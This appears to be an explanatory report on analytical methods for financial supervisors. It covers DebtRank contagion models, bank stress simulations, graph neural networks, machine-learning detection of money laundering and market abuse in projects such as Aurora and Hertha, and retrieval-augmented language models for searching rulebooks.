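Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, an earlier paper that gave the method its name, proposed a rule in which distress spreads before anyone else fails. At each step t, the computer updates every bank i as follows:

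hᵢ(t) = min{1, hᵢ(t − 1) + Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ × hⱼ(t − 1)}

- hᵢ(t) is the share of bank i's equity that it has lost by step t, from 0 (unharmed) to 1 (failed).
- hⱼ(t − 1) is the same share for bank j, one step earlier.
- Wⱼᵢ is the impact of bank j on bank i, which is the amount i has lent to j divided by i's equity, with a maximum of 1.
- Σⱼ means adding up over the banks j that first became distressed at step t − 1.
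- min{1, …} stops a bank from losing more than all of its equity.

Suppose bank A has equity of 50 and has lent 20 to bank B. B has equity of 20 and has lent 10 to bank C. C fails, and B recovers nothing.

C's impact on B is 10/20 = 0.5. Since C has failed, its h is 1, and B loses 0.5 × 1 = 50% of its equity. B's impact on A is 20/50 = 0.4, so at the next step A loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of its equity, or 10.

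| Bank | Equity | Loss, default-only rule | Loss, DebtRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| A | 50 | 0 | 10 (20%) |

Under the default-only rule A loses nothing, because B still has equity of 10 and can repay its loan in full.

C's DebtRank is the sum of these losses, each weighted by the lender's share of all lending in the network. A has made two-thirds of the loans and B one-third, so C's DebtRank is 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.3. This means C's failure would affect 30% of the economic value in the network.

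Real networks contain loops. If C had also lent to A, A's distress would come back to C, then to B, and so on. To avoid counting the same loss repeatedly, Battiston and colleagues let each bank pass on distress only once. Bardoscia and colleagues objected that this can badly underestimate losses, since a bank may pass on a small early loss and then cannot pass on a much larger one. In their version, banks pass on every new loss. On their European data, this made total losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large.

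Network analysis can also show when loops of lending between banks become dangerous. Suppose two banks have lent to each other, and each loan equals half the lender's equity. If one bank loses 10% of its equity, the other loses 5%, which adds a 2.5% loss at the first, and the effect dies out. If each loan is 1.2 times the lender's equity, the 10% loss causes a 12% loss at the other bank, then a further 14.4% at the first, and so on until a bank fails. In a whole network, shocks fade if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of loans, each divided by the lender's equity, is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, regardless of how they started. A supervisor with data on the real exposures could track this eigenvalue over time.

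### Which loss rule is right?

An obvious objection to DebtRank is that it records a loss for bank A, which will get all its money back if B survives. C failed to repay 10, yet the three banks' lenders have recorded losses of 20.

Defenders reply that a loan to a weakened bank is worth less even if the bank never defaults. *Leveraging the network* (2015) argues that in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, losses from such revaluations, which the default-only rule ignores, were much higher than losses from defaults. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) reports that studies of real interbank networks rarely find that a few failures set off chains of defaults, but that losses can spread without default and through other channels, such as forced sales.

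This shows that the default-only rule is too weak, but it doesn't show that DebtRank is right. DebtRank cuts the value of A's loan by half because B has lost half its equity. Suppose instead that B's chance of failing before the loan falls due has risen from 1% to 10%, and that A would recover nothing if B failed. The loan is then worth about 9% less, and A loses a little under 4% of its equity instead of 20%. *Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015) raises the related problem that, under DebtRank, even small daily movements in a bank's equity noticeably change the value of other banks' loans to it.

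A rule based on the chance of default seems more defensible than either extreme, though it needs an estimate of that chance. Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues (2017) used such a rule in *The decline of solvency contagion risk*.

### Results for real banks

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. The institutions' average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak, when many could each have affected more than 70% of the network's value. But the loans between these institutions were secret, so Battiston and colleagues based the links on the institutions' shareholdings in each other at the end of 2007, and they urged caution for this reason. The model also kept the links fixed while scaling their impact to each institution's falling stock market value, so the rise in DebtRank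 mostly reflects share prices, which supervisors could already see.

In Bardoscia and colleagues' 2015 study, a 0.5% fall in the value of banks' assets outside the interbank market caused total losses three times the direct losses in normal periods and six times the direct losses in the crisis. The banks whose distress did the most harm to others were also the most vulnerable to distress themselves.

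By contrast, the 2017 study, which used real exposures between British banks, found that the risk of contagion fell sharply after the crisis and was negligible by 2015, because banks had more capital and had lent less to each other. The two studies differ in the banks they cover, their data and their loss rules. It would be rash to treat "three to six times" as a fact about banking without knowing how much of it comes from DebtRank's steep write-downs.

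The *Macroprudential stress test of the euro area banking system* (2019) estimated a larger effect. In a severe recession, contagion between banks could lower their main capital ratio by a further 0.75 percentage points by the end of 2020, assuming that banks short of capital would default on loans from other banks and withdraw short-term funding from them.

Covi, Kok and Meller found that complex network measures on average closely matched simple indicators based on size. The simple indicators may therefore be enough for a supervisor who only wants to list the most important banks, but they can't show which banks would lose money after a particular failure.

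### When banks react

The rules described so far treat banks as passive. In a real crisis, depositors withdraw money, lenders refuse to renew loans and banks sell assets, which can spread losses further than the original defaults do. In March 2023, fear spread from Silicon Valley Bank to other banks in a way that no one could have predicted from a map of the loans between them.

Covi and Škrinjarić (2025), in *Measuring the stability of the banking system*, tried to answer this objection with a Bank of England model of seven large British banks. For each quarter from early 2015 to early 2024, the model runs 10,000 simulations in which random groups of the banks' borrowers default. The banks lose money on loans and securities, and the defaulting borrowers withdraw their deposits. If a bank's capital falls too low, other firms pull out their short-term funding. The bank can borrow to replace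 it, at a higher interest rate if it looks weak. If this is not enough, or if its debts have become too large relative to its capital, it sells securities. The sales push down prices and cause losses for every bank that holds the same securities. The model then writes off loans to any banks that have failed and repeats these reactions once.

On average over the period, the seven banks had a 1% chance of losing about £95 billion or more in a year. At that level of severity, the losses broke down as follows:

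| Source | Average effect (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| Credit and market losses | −87 |
| Operating income | +16 |
| Forced sales of securities | −23 |
| Higher funding costs | −0.3 |
| Failures among the seven banks | −0.04 |

In the model, forced sales caused more than 500 times as much loss as direct contagion between the banks. The model counts direct contagion only when a bank defaults, but a harsher rule could hardly change the result. By the paper's figures, the banks' exposures to each other were only 0.01% to 0.02% of their assets, or around £1 billion in total. The true exposures may well be larger, because the model leaves out derivatives, which make up about 6% of the banks' assets and 11% of their liabilities. A supervisor of these banks would probably learn more from mapping their shared holdings than from mapping their loans to each other.

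Reactions raised the average bank's estimated chance of default within a year from 0.43% to 0.7%. In early 2024, however, they slightly lowered the estimated chance, because selling assets shrank the banks' balance sheets more than the losses shrank their capital.

The reactions are still assumptions, though Covi and Škrinjarić based them on past data and other research where they could. For example, each bank in the model sells the same proportion of every security it holds, whereas a real bank might start with whatever is easiest to sell. The model has not been fully tested against a real crisis. Its estimates were close to those implied by share prices in normal times, but much lower during the pandemic. Covi and Škrinjarić think the market overreacted. That is plausible, but the absence of a banking crisis doesn't prove it, because governments and central banks were also intervening heavily.

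### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network learns the rule for spreading losses from data, whereas in the methods above an analyst writes it. The network starts with a list of numbers for each bank, such as its capital and liquidity ratios. It then combines each bank's numbers with those of the banks linked to it, and may repeat this step to include information from banks further away. It learns how to combine the numbers by training on cases with known results.

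There are few records of losses spreading from bank to bank, so researchers train graph neural networks on simulations or on other outcomes they can measure. In *Prediction of Bank Credit Ratings using Heterogeneous Topological Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, the neural network predicts banks' credit ratings from a lending network. Only 25% of connected banks had the same rating, so the neural network could not predict a bank's rating just by copying its neighbours' ratings.

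Umeorah and Fadina (2026), in *A Temporal Multiplex Graph Neural Network for Systemic Risk Transmission*, used real data on 29 large banks from 1998 to 2025. Their model predicts the next quarter's change in the price of insurance against a bank's default. This price was available for 17 of the banks. Links in the model's network connect banks with similar balance sheets, banks whose liquidity has moved together, and each bank with its home country. They do not represent loans.

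On held-out test data, the model was significantly more accurate than regression, boosted trees and two simpler graph networks. But its average squared error was only 6% below that of assuming the price would not change, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). It predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, which is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Boosted trees, which did not use the links, were correct 58% of the time.

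To see how trouble might spread, Umeorah and Fadina worsened one bank's figures at a time and recorded how the predictions for all the banks changed. The forecasts were tested on real data, but the contagion results come from these simulated shocks and are unstable. When the researchers measured liquidity links over six quarters instead of eight, only one of the five most important banks stayed in the top five, though the forecasts were about as accurate as before. A supervisor therefore can't rely on forecast accuracy to choose between different maps of contagion.

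Other recent work is at an early stage or concerns different markets. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) uses graphs to look for signs of a coming market crash and describes its findings as preliminary. *DeXposure-FM* (2026) adapts a pretrained graph model to credit exposures in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain take the place of banks. Many of these exposures are recorded on public blockchains, which makes them easier to study than bank loans. It is unclear how well the lessons would apply to banks.

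A supervisor who has the exposure reports has little reason yet to replace an explicit loss rule with a graph neural network. With the explicit rule, staff can trace a loss at bank A to a particular loan to bank B and ask A about it.

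## How do models pick out suspicious payments, trades and reports?

The law requires banks to monitor their customers' payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities, usually a national financial intelligence unit. Banks commonly do this with fixed rules, which raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Machine learning can do better, especially when it can follow money from one bank to another. However, most of the evidence comes from crimes that researchers invented, because reliable records of real ones are scarce. Following money between banks also means examining the payments of many innocent people.

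### Fixed rules

A fixed rule might flag every cash deposit above €10,000, or every transfer to certain countries. These rules are easy to write and explain, and they work reasonably well for common, well-understood patterns. But people also make large payments for ordinary reasons, such as buying a car or sharing out an inheritance. *Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the BIS Innovation Hub, cites estimates that 90% to 95% of the alerts from fixed rules are false alarms.

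False alerts outnumber correct ones mostly because crime is rare. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) treats 0.04% as a realistic share of criminal payments, or 400 in a million. Suppose a rule catches half of those 400 and flags 1% of the legitimate payments. The bank then gets 200 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

Someone has to examine each alert. According to the Aurora report, a director of one large financial institution told a supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the economic benefit of an ordinary customer. Banks still have good reason to tolerate false alarms, because they can face penalties for processing illegal payments. *Anomaly detection in cross-country money transfer temporal networks* (2023) notes that the experts who review payments are also liable for failing to report a suspicious one, and that their liability increases with how implausible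 the payment was. Banks therefore tend to report too much, and some drop customers who look risky, which can leave people without a bank account.

Rules also miss a lot. The Aurora report estimates that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money, though any such figure is partly a guess. A rule finds only what its author thought of, and criminals can adapt to a threshold that never changes. Even so, El Harras and Salahddine say that replacing rules with machine learning is more of an aspiration than a reality.

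### Compressing and rebuilding

With anomaly detection, nobody has to describe the crime in advance, because the model only learns what ordinary records look like.

One common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training adjusts the network to rebuild ordinary records as accurately as possible. The compressed version can't hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in the data, and it rebuilds records poorly when they break those regularities.

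The rebuilding error, RE, measures how badly:

RE(a) = ½ × Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the i-th number in the original record, âᵢ is its rebuilt version, and Σᵢ means summing over all the numbers. The model flags the record if the error reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned from data on thousands of cafés that weekly card takings are usually about four times cash deposits. It can then compress a café's two figures into one number, which roughly represents the café's size, and rebuild both figures from that number. The amounts below are in thousands of euros.

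| Café | Card takings | Cash deposits | Rebuilt as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 2 | 8 and 2 | 0 |
| Large | 40 | 10 | 40 and 10 | 0 |
| Unusual | 7 | 6 | 8 and 2 | 8.5 |

The error for the unusual café is ½ × [(8 − 7)² + (2 − 6)²] = 8.5. A fixed rule that flagged cash deposits above €8,000 would have picked out the large café but not this one. The unusual café may be passing off criminal cash as takings, or its card machine may have broken down for half the week, and the model can't distinguish between the two.

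*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) sets the alert threshold so that 99.5% of legitimate payments in a separate sample fall below it. About one legitimate payment in 200 should therefore trigger an alert. In a system with a million payments a day, that would be about 5,000 false alarms.

The Rwandan autoencoder was trained only on payments labelled as legitimate. This is a sensible precaution, because a network trained on a lot of laundering may learn to reconstruct those payments well too. But somebody has to sort the training data first, and a bank that has missed most of its laundering can't do this reliably.

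An isolation forest uses decision trees to look for anomalies. Each tree repeatedly splits the records at random until every record is separated from the others. Unusual records tend to end up alone after only a few splits.

Auditors and supervisors can use the same methods on accounts. *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017) applies them to accounting records, which are too numerous for anyone to read line by line. An entry can be unusual even if each part of it is common. For example, a company may often pay a certain supplier and often record travel costs, but never have recorded a payment to that supplier as travel. The first such entry could be a disguised payment or a clerk's mistake, and a supervisor would want to know about either if it affected the figures in a bank's report.

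### Tests on real payment systems

Central banks run or oversee the systems through which banks pay each other, so they have plenty of real data but very few real emergencies to test a model on.

*Anomaly Detection in Real-Time Gross Settlement Systems* (Triepels, Daniels and Heijmans, 2017), a study at the Dutch central bank, used about two million payments from 2014 between the 20 largest banks in the Dutch part of TARGET2, then the euro area's system for large payments. The researchers added up the payments in each 15-minute interval. Each interval's record contained 400 numbers, one for the amount that each bank sent to each of the 20, including transfers between its own accounts. They trained an autoencoder, which compressed each record to 160 numbers, on six months of data and tested it on September and October.

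To imitate a bank run, Triepels and colleagues added payments out of one large bank during the last 7 or 14 working days of the test. The added payments averaged €10,000 at the start and €10 million by the final interval. The rebuilding error rose rapidly as the run developed, and the largest errors were in the payments leaving the stressed bank. They showed this with charts but did not report rates of false alarms and misses, so it is hard to judge how much warning a supervisor would have had.

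The real data also contained a short period of high errors. The researchers investigated and found a few very large payments but no clear sign of stress, and suspected chance. A supervisor would have had to make the same enquiries before ruling out a problem. A follow-up paper, *Detection and explanation of anomalous payment behavior in real-time gross settlement systems* (2018), makes such enquiries easier with a procedure that measures how much of an anomaly one bank's inflows or outflows explain.

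Sabetti and Heijmans (2020), in *Shallow or deep?*, ran a similar test on the Canadian system for everyday payments such as wages, bills and cheques. That system handles about 30 million payments a day for 11 participants, which gives 110 daily flows from one participant to another. The researchers trained the autoencoder on roughly ten years of ordinary days and tested it on the days when at least one participant owed an exceptionally large amount at settlement.

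Errors were higher on average on the exceptional days, but some ordinary days had large errors and some exceptional days had below-average ones. No threshold could therefore separate the two groups cleanly, and Sabetti and Heijmans leave the choice of threshold to the expert in charge.

The model did better on a simulated bank run, in which one participant's outflows grew and its inflows shrank by half a standard deviation each week. The error rose substantially within a week. This is encouraging, but a steady, one-way change is probably easier to detect than a real run, which might come in bursts or stop when the bank runs out of money.

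In 2016, hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. To detect such payments, Desai, Kosse and Sharples (2024), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, designed a two-step check using data from Canada's system for large transfers. First, boosted trees predict whether each payment was sent in the morning or the afternoon. Payments they predict correctly count as typical, and the rest go to an isolation forest, which scores how unusual each one is.

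This avoids the need for examples of attacks, because every payment comes with a time. The first step caught 93% of the payments that the researchers had altered, and the isolation forest gave altered payments scores about twice as high as the originals. But the researchers chose the alterations, and an attacker might do something else, so 93% is a poor guide to how many real attacks the method would catch.

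An anomaly may also come from a technical fault rather than from crime or a bank in trouble. *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (2025) uses anomaly detection to find faults in TIPS, the euro area's instant payment system, where they can lengthen processing times or reduce the volume of completed payments. The paper tests the method on both real and simulated incidents. It could use real ones because a system operator usually finds out that something has broken, whereas a bank often never finds out whether a payment was laundering.

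An anomaly shows only that a record differs from what the model learned. It can justify a closer look, but it isn't evidence of an offence. Laundering that resembles ordinary business gets a low anomaly score, so a low score doesn't prove innocence.

### Following money from bank to bank

Launderers often move money through several accounts at different banks to hide where it came from. Suppose a launderer sends the proceeds of a fraud from one account to five others, each at a different bank, and then moves most of the money into a single account at another bank. Each of the five banks in the middle sees a customer receive one payment and make one. Only someone who sees all ten payments can tell that the money was split up and brought back together.

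An analyst can map these accounts and payments as a network, then measure how many different people an account deals with and how quickly money leaves after arriving. A model can use these measurements alongside the payment amounts, or a graph neural network can learn directly from the links. But a suspicious pattern can have an innocent cause here too. If a sports club refunds its members and they all then pay the same travel agent, the payments form the same pattern as the fraud.

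No single bank has this view, but a payment system's operator has it for every payment in the system. The BIS Innovation Hub has run two projects to test how much the wider view helps.

### Project Aurora

Aurora used synthetic data, which a computer generated to resemble real payments. The data covered two months of payments between 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, who used 29 financial institutions. The team used patterns in real domestic payments to simulate who would deal with whom, then generated the payments. It checked the results against real data and official statistics. Finally, it added laundering schemes that passed money through layers of accounts or split it into small amounts.

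The team compared fixed rules with logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, a graph neural network and an isolation forest. Each had to identify the launderers from one institution's payments, one country's payments or all the payments.

The fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone. Machine learning found more than twice as many from the same data. With payments from all six countries, the graph neural network found about 80%.

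The team then repeated the test with privacy protections. In the pooled arrangements, institutions encrypted details that identify people and added random noise to the other payment data before sharing both. In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own payment data and shares only the changes to the model, which a central server combines. The table compares the results with those from fixed rules that each institution applied alone.

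| Arrangement | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no sharing | Up to 25% | – |
| One pool for all countries | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning between countries | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Separate national pools | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Federated learning only, no pools | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

Aurora's best-known result is that its methods found up to three times as many launderers with up to 80% fewer false alarms. If this held in practice, it would greatly change the work of compliance staff. Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts are correct today. Tripling the correct alerts and cutting the 95 false ones by 80% would leave 15 correct alerts and 19 false ones, so nearly half would be correct.

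But the headline figures combine the effects of a better model and more data. Machine learning more than doubled the number of launderers found without any data sharing, and a bank could adopt it without new laws or a shared database. Sharing mattered more for false alarms, which fell by about 40% when institutions used machine learning alone and by about 75% when the models also had data on the whole country's payments.

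The choice of laundering schemes also favoured data sharing. The report calls them "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project", one of which was to compare narrow and wide views of the data. A wider view would presumably help less with crimes that take place within one bank.

### Project Hertha

Hertha, a joint project with the Bank of England, examined how much more crime banks would find if the operator of a country's retail payment system looked for suspicious patterns and sent the banks risk scores.

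The synthetic dataset was much larger this time, with 308 million payments over a year between 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The team trained a generative model on anonymised bank data, used the model to simulate customers representative of the United Kingdom, and planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The banks could see everything about their own customers. The operator could see every payment in its system, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identifiers for the sender and recipient.

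The models were trained on seven of the ten types and then tested on all ten. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest, so none could do better just by flagging more.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator's scores helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts overall, or five more in every hundred. For new types of scheme, the improvement was 26%. The scores were most useful for complex schemes that involved many accounts at different banks, and less useful for schemes with few accounts or a mix of cash and other payments.

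These gains are far smaller than Aurora's, mainly because Hertha compared sharing with banks that already used machine learning, while Aurora compared it with fixed rules. Hertha therefore gives a better idea of what sharing adds for a bank that already has a good model, at least within one country. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the improvement "material, but small".

A bank that relied entirely on the operator's score would have done about 10% worse than with its own monitoring, on a measure that averages precision over different thresholds. The best approach was to feed the score into the bank's own model, which could learn from past investigations when to rely on it. This approach only works if banks keep telling the operator what happened to the accounts it flagged.

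In Hertha, the operator's anomaly detection model, which had no labelled examples of crime, found only 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for a model trained on examples. Even for new types of scheme, where anomaly detection ought to have an advantage, it found 5% and the trained model found 31%. Between 92% and 95% of the anomaly detection model's flags were false alarms, about the same share as banks reportedly get from fixed rules. Supervisors should therefore be sceptical of claims that a product can find unknown crimes just by looking for unusual behaviour.

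Still, the trained models had an advantage over those used in practice, because the team knew exactly which accounts were criminal. A bank would have to train its model on cases it had confirmed or reported in the past. If fixed rules found most of those cases, the model may mainly learn to imitate the rules.

### Explaining a flag to a bank

A bank that receives a score based on other banks' payments has to decide whether to investigate, but can't see most of the network that made the account look suspicious. In the fraud example above, one of the five banks in the middle would learn only that its customer was high-risk.

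The BIS Innovation Hub suggests sending the score with the suspected type of scheme, the variables that influenced the score (such as unusual amounts or timing), and the other banks whose customers seem to be involved. This would give an investigator somewhere to start. But naming the other banks reveals something about their customers, who may have done nothing wrong.

The choice of model affects how much an operator can explain. Hertha's team considered its decision trees fairly easy to explain, because an analyst can identify the measurements that mattered. A deep-learning model that worked from the raw sequence of payments was much harder to interpret, but it was better at finding new types of scheme. It raised the operator's average precision on these from 0.10 to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1.

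One way to explain a model's output is to train a second model to estimate which variables mattered to the first. Hertha's team recommended this for deep learning but did not test whether such explanations help investigators make better decisions. An explanation could also make a false alarm more convincing. For example, "money left within an hour of arriving" could make an investigator suspect someone who paid their rent on the day their salary came in.

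### What synthetic data leave out

Researchers use synthetic data because they can rarely get real data. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority built a synthetic set from real retail banking data, and explains in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* that legal and privacy constraints often prevent firms from sharing the originals. Researchers also know every crime in the synthetic data, so they can calculate a model's true recall, which is the share of crimes it catches.

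Researchers can make the ordinary payments in such data quite realistic by checking them against real statistics. They can't check the crimes this way because nobody knows what undetected laundering looks like, so they base the schemes on published cases and expert opinion. The tests therefore measure how well the models find patterns that experts already knew about. Even Hertha's "new" types were new only to the model, since someone on the project had designed them.

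Both projects also simplified the world in ways that would tend to help the models:

- Aurora's data had no missing fields, and all the institutions recorded payments in the same format.
- Aurora's laundering schemes lasted no more than 14 days, and the team assumed that criminals' habits would stay the same over time.
- Hertha's data had no business accounts, although criminals can hide behind companies and many legitimate businesses move money in complicated ways.

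Synthetic data are also poorly suited to testing for unfairness. The Aurora report argues that its design reduced the risk of bias, partly because the data did not include gender or other demographic details. Leaving out these details stops a model from using them directly, but it also meant that nobody could check whether the model flagged innocent customers from some groups, such as migrants who send money home, more often than others.

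Some of these problems would make real results worse than the simulated ones, while more information about customers could make them better. The only way to find out is to run the models on real payments alongside existing systems. The BIS Innovation Hub called for such trials in 2023. In July 2025, it announced a second phase of *Project Aurora* that aims to carry them out, beginning with a call for case studies of privacy technology. It also lists *Project Hertha* as ongoing, with the Central Bank of Chile as an additional partner.

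### The cost in privacy

The model examined every account in Hertha's data, although 99 of every 100 had no connection with crime. A person's payments can reveal where they live, whom they support and which clinic they visit. Banks already hold this information about their own customers, but pooling it lets one organisation see payments across many banks, and a government or a thief could misuse that access. The Aurora report warns that such a collection could become a "honeypot" for organised criminals, corrupt insiders and hostile states.

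Technology can reduce this risk, but the Aurora tests showed its limits. The team first tried to protect all the data with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer make calculations on data without decrypting it. The encrypted payments took up so much space that this was unworkable, even with 70 gigabytes of memory. So the team encrypted only the identifying details and relied on noise to protect the rest.

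Encrypted data aren't necessarily anonymous. Anyone with the key can recover the names, and someone has to be able to do so for the system to lead to an investigation. Adding noise makes it harder to link a payment to a person, but an attacker who already knows a few of that person's payments may still be able to. Federated learning avoids pooling the payments, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of them from the changes to the model.

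Stronger privacy protection can also make the tools less useful. In Aurora, federated learning without any pools cut false alarms by 40%, half the reduction from a single cross-border pool. False alarms harm privacy too, so the choice is not simply between privacy and catching criminals. Each false alarm may lead a stranger to look through an innocent person's payments, and the bank may sometimes close the account. If an operator sent the same mistaken flag to several banks, that person could lose all their accounts at once.

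Hertha's approach seems a reasonable compromise. The operator analyses only data that already pass through its system, uses coded identifiers, and leaves the decision to investigate with the bank that knows the customer. But the benefit was five more illicit accounts in every hundred, and legislators would have to decide whether that justifies monitoring everyone's payments. Such a system would also need a clear legal basis and strict limits on other uses of the data, which could also show who donates to a political party.

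### Trades and messages

Market surveillance works in much the same way. Supervisors and trading venues look for insider dealing, which means trading on important information that is not yet public, and for manipulation, such as creating a false impression of demand for a share. A fixed rule might flag anyone who makes a large purchase shortly before a takeover bid. A model can instead compare each trade with the account's own history and with similar accounts. If someone who normally invests €2,000 at a time spends €80,000 on one company the day before a bid, the trade will stand out in both comparisons. The buyer may have had inside information or may have believed a newspaper rumour.

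Triepels and colleagues mention a 2004 study that used decision trees, neural networks and other methods to look for insider dealing in combined share, option and news data. News helps because it shows when information became public.

Labels are as scarce in trading surveillance as in money laundering. In *Algorithmic trading surveillance*, a student thesis at Uppsala University, Larsson (2020) used an isolation forest and an autoencoder to look for unusual behaviour in real trading data because no trades were labelled as proper or improper. This is a practical choice, but without labels a researcher can't calculate how many of the flags are right.

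By 2017, the Monetary Authority of Singapore was running a system to detect collusive and circular trading. Network analysis is well suited to this task. Suppose account A sells 10,000 shares to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A. The market records a volume of 30,000 shares, but nobody's holding has changed. A program can search for such loops and for accounts that trade heavily with each other while their holdings stay about the same.

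Market makers, firms that make money by standing ready to buy and sell all day, also trade heavily with little change in their holdings. An investigator therefore needs to find out who controls the accounts and whether the trades had a genuine purpose.

Traders' messages can help explain why they traded, which trading data seldom reveal. The simplest form of communications surveillance searches for suspicious words, but like other fixed rules it raises false alarms, because traders use words like "guarantee" and "secret" in jokes and ordinary business. A model that considers the whole conversation can rule out some of these false alarms, and software can match the remaining messages with trades made around the same time. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies are themselves using AI to monitor communications and firms' exposures.

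Scanning messages is more intrusive than scanning trades, because people also write to colleagues about their health and families. A supervisor can limit the intrusion by scanning trades first and asking a firm only for messages connected with a suspicious trade. But this would miss a plan that traders had discussed and not yet carried out.

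## What can language models do with supervisory documents?

Language models can help supervisors draft and summarise documents, find the rules and past decisions that bear on a case, and compare a firm's documents with the rules. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, they found much of what researchers were looking for, but missed some of it and sometimes misstated the rules. Their output is much quicker to check if the tool quotes the passage it relied on.

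### Three kinds of use

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS, surveyed authorities about their use of generative AI, mostly language models. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) sorts most of the uses they described into three groups.

The simplest use is basic document processing, such as summarising a news article about a bank or tidying the draft of an inspection report. Most tools already in use were for this kind of work, and many were public products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Summarising also ranked first in Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026).

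The second group, knowledge management, covers tools that find rules and past decisions. One authority was building a chatbot to search past disputes between financial firms and their customers, answer questions about them and draft summaries. The authority supports a system that settles these disputes, and wants similar cases to have similar outcomes.

In document review, the model also assesses a firm's submission. The largest banks must keep a recovery plan, which explains how they would restore their finances after a severe shock. These plans vary greatly in format. One authority was developing a tool that checks whether a plan contains the required elements, gives its reasons and marks points for a supervisor to examine before making the final assessment.

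Mistakes are harder to catch in more ambitious tasks. Someone who asks for a clearer letter already knows what it should contain, but someone who asks which rules apply may not notice that one is missing. To check whether a long recovery plan is complete, they would have to read the plan themselves. Another authority was developing a tool that uses board minutes to estimate how far each director dominates the discussion. Its estimates would be hard to check even against the minutes, which contain only what the secretary chose to write down.

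The ECB's Delphi tool combines market indicators and social media information on a single dashboard to show emerging risks at each bank. Firms are also building tools to review documents. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from a bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan applications for exceptions, missing information and possible violations.

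### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model that answers without access to the rulebook can make up a plausible rule or leave out a condition, and its answers may miss rule changes made after its training. People often call such false statements hallucinations.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces this problem by giving the model relevant passages along with the question. It usually works like this:

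1. Software splits the rulebook into short passages.
2. An encoder, usually a small language model, converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings should get similar lists.
3. When a supervisor asks a question, the encoder converts the question in the same way.
4. The software compares the question's list with that of every passage and ranks the passages by similarity.
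5. It puts the top passages into the prompt with the question, and tells the model to answer only from them and to cite them.
6. The language model writes the answer.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and p is the passage's. To get q · p, the computer multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds the results. |q| and |p| are the lengths of the arrows.

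Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which mean little individually. Suppose an embedding had only two, the first high for text about cash reserves and the second for text about reporting. A question about how to report cash reserves might be (4, 3), a rule on that subject (3, 4), and a rule purely about reporting (0, 5). The question's similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 to the relevant rule and 15/25 = 0.6 to the other, so the relevant rule ranks higher.

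Rulebooks are hard to search with embeddings. Two rules may have nearly the same wording but apply to different kinds of firm, so their embeddings will be close even though only one answers the question. Because exact terms and rule numbers matter, many systems combine embeddings with keyword search.

### How good is the search?

*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tests several search methods on the 13,705 passages in the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. For each question, the researchers knew which passage held the answer and counted how often it appeared among the top ten results.

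| Search method | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Encoder trained on legal text, but not for search | 26% |
| Keyword search | 68% |
| Best general-purpose encoder tested | 76% |
| Legal encoder trained for search, plus keywords | 77% |

The legal encoder covered the vocabulary but was almost useless until the researchers trained it to match questions with passages. Even the best method failed to retrieve the right passage in nearly a quarter of cases. In those cases, the language model has to respond that it can't answer, or it may rely on a rule that merely looks similar.

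The improvement over keyword search was fairly modest, and a test at the ECB found an even smaller one. When the ECB examines a model that a bank uses to calculate its capital requirements, the inspectors record each shortcoming as a "finding", and supervisors then decide what the bank must do about it. Supervisors try to treat similar findings alike, and *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (Aarab, 2025) describes a system built to help them by searching about 7,000 earlier findings.

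Aarab scored each method from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that all the known similar findings came at the top of the list. Keyword search and an encoder trained on the findings each scored 0.82, and a combination of the two scored 0.83. All three methods took account of which articles of the EU's capital rules each finding cited. Using these citations alone raised the score of a random ordering from 0.07 to 0.57, so much of the methods' performance came from article numbers that supervisors had already written into the findings.

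These scores come from searches of random samples of the database, which is easier than searching all of it. Aarab also asked experts to judge the results for seven findings, and on average the combined method placed a similar finding among the first three. Seven findings are too few to distinguish good methods from slightly better ones. Because the system only retrieves existing findings and writes no text, it can't invent a precedent as a chatbot can.

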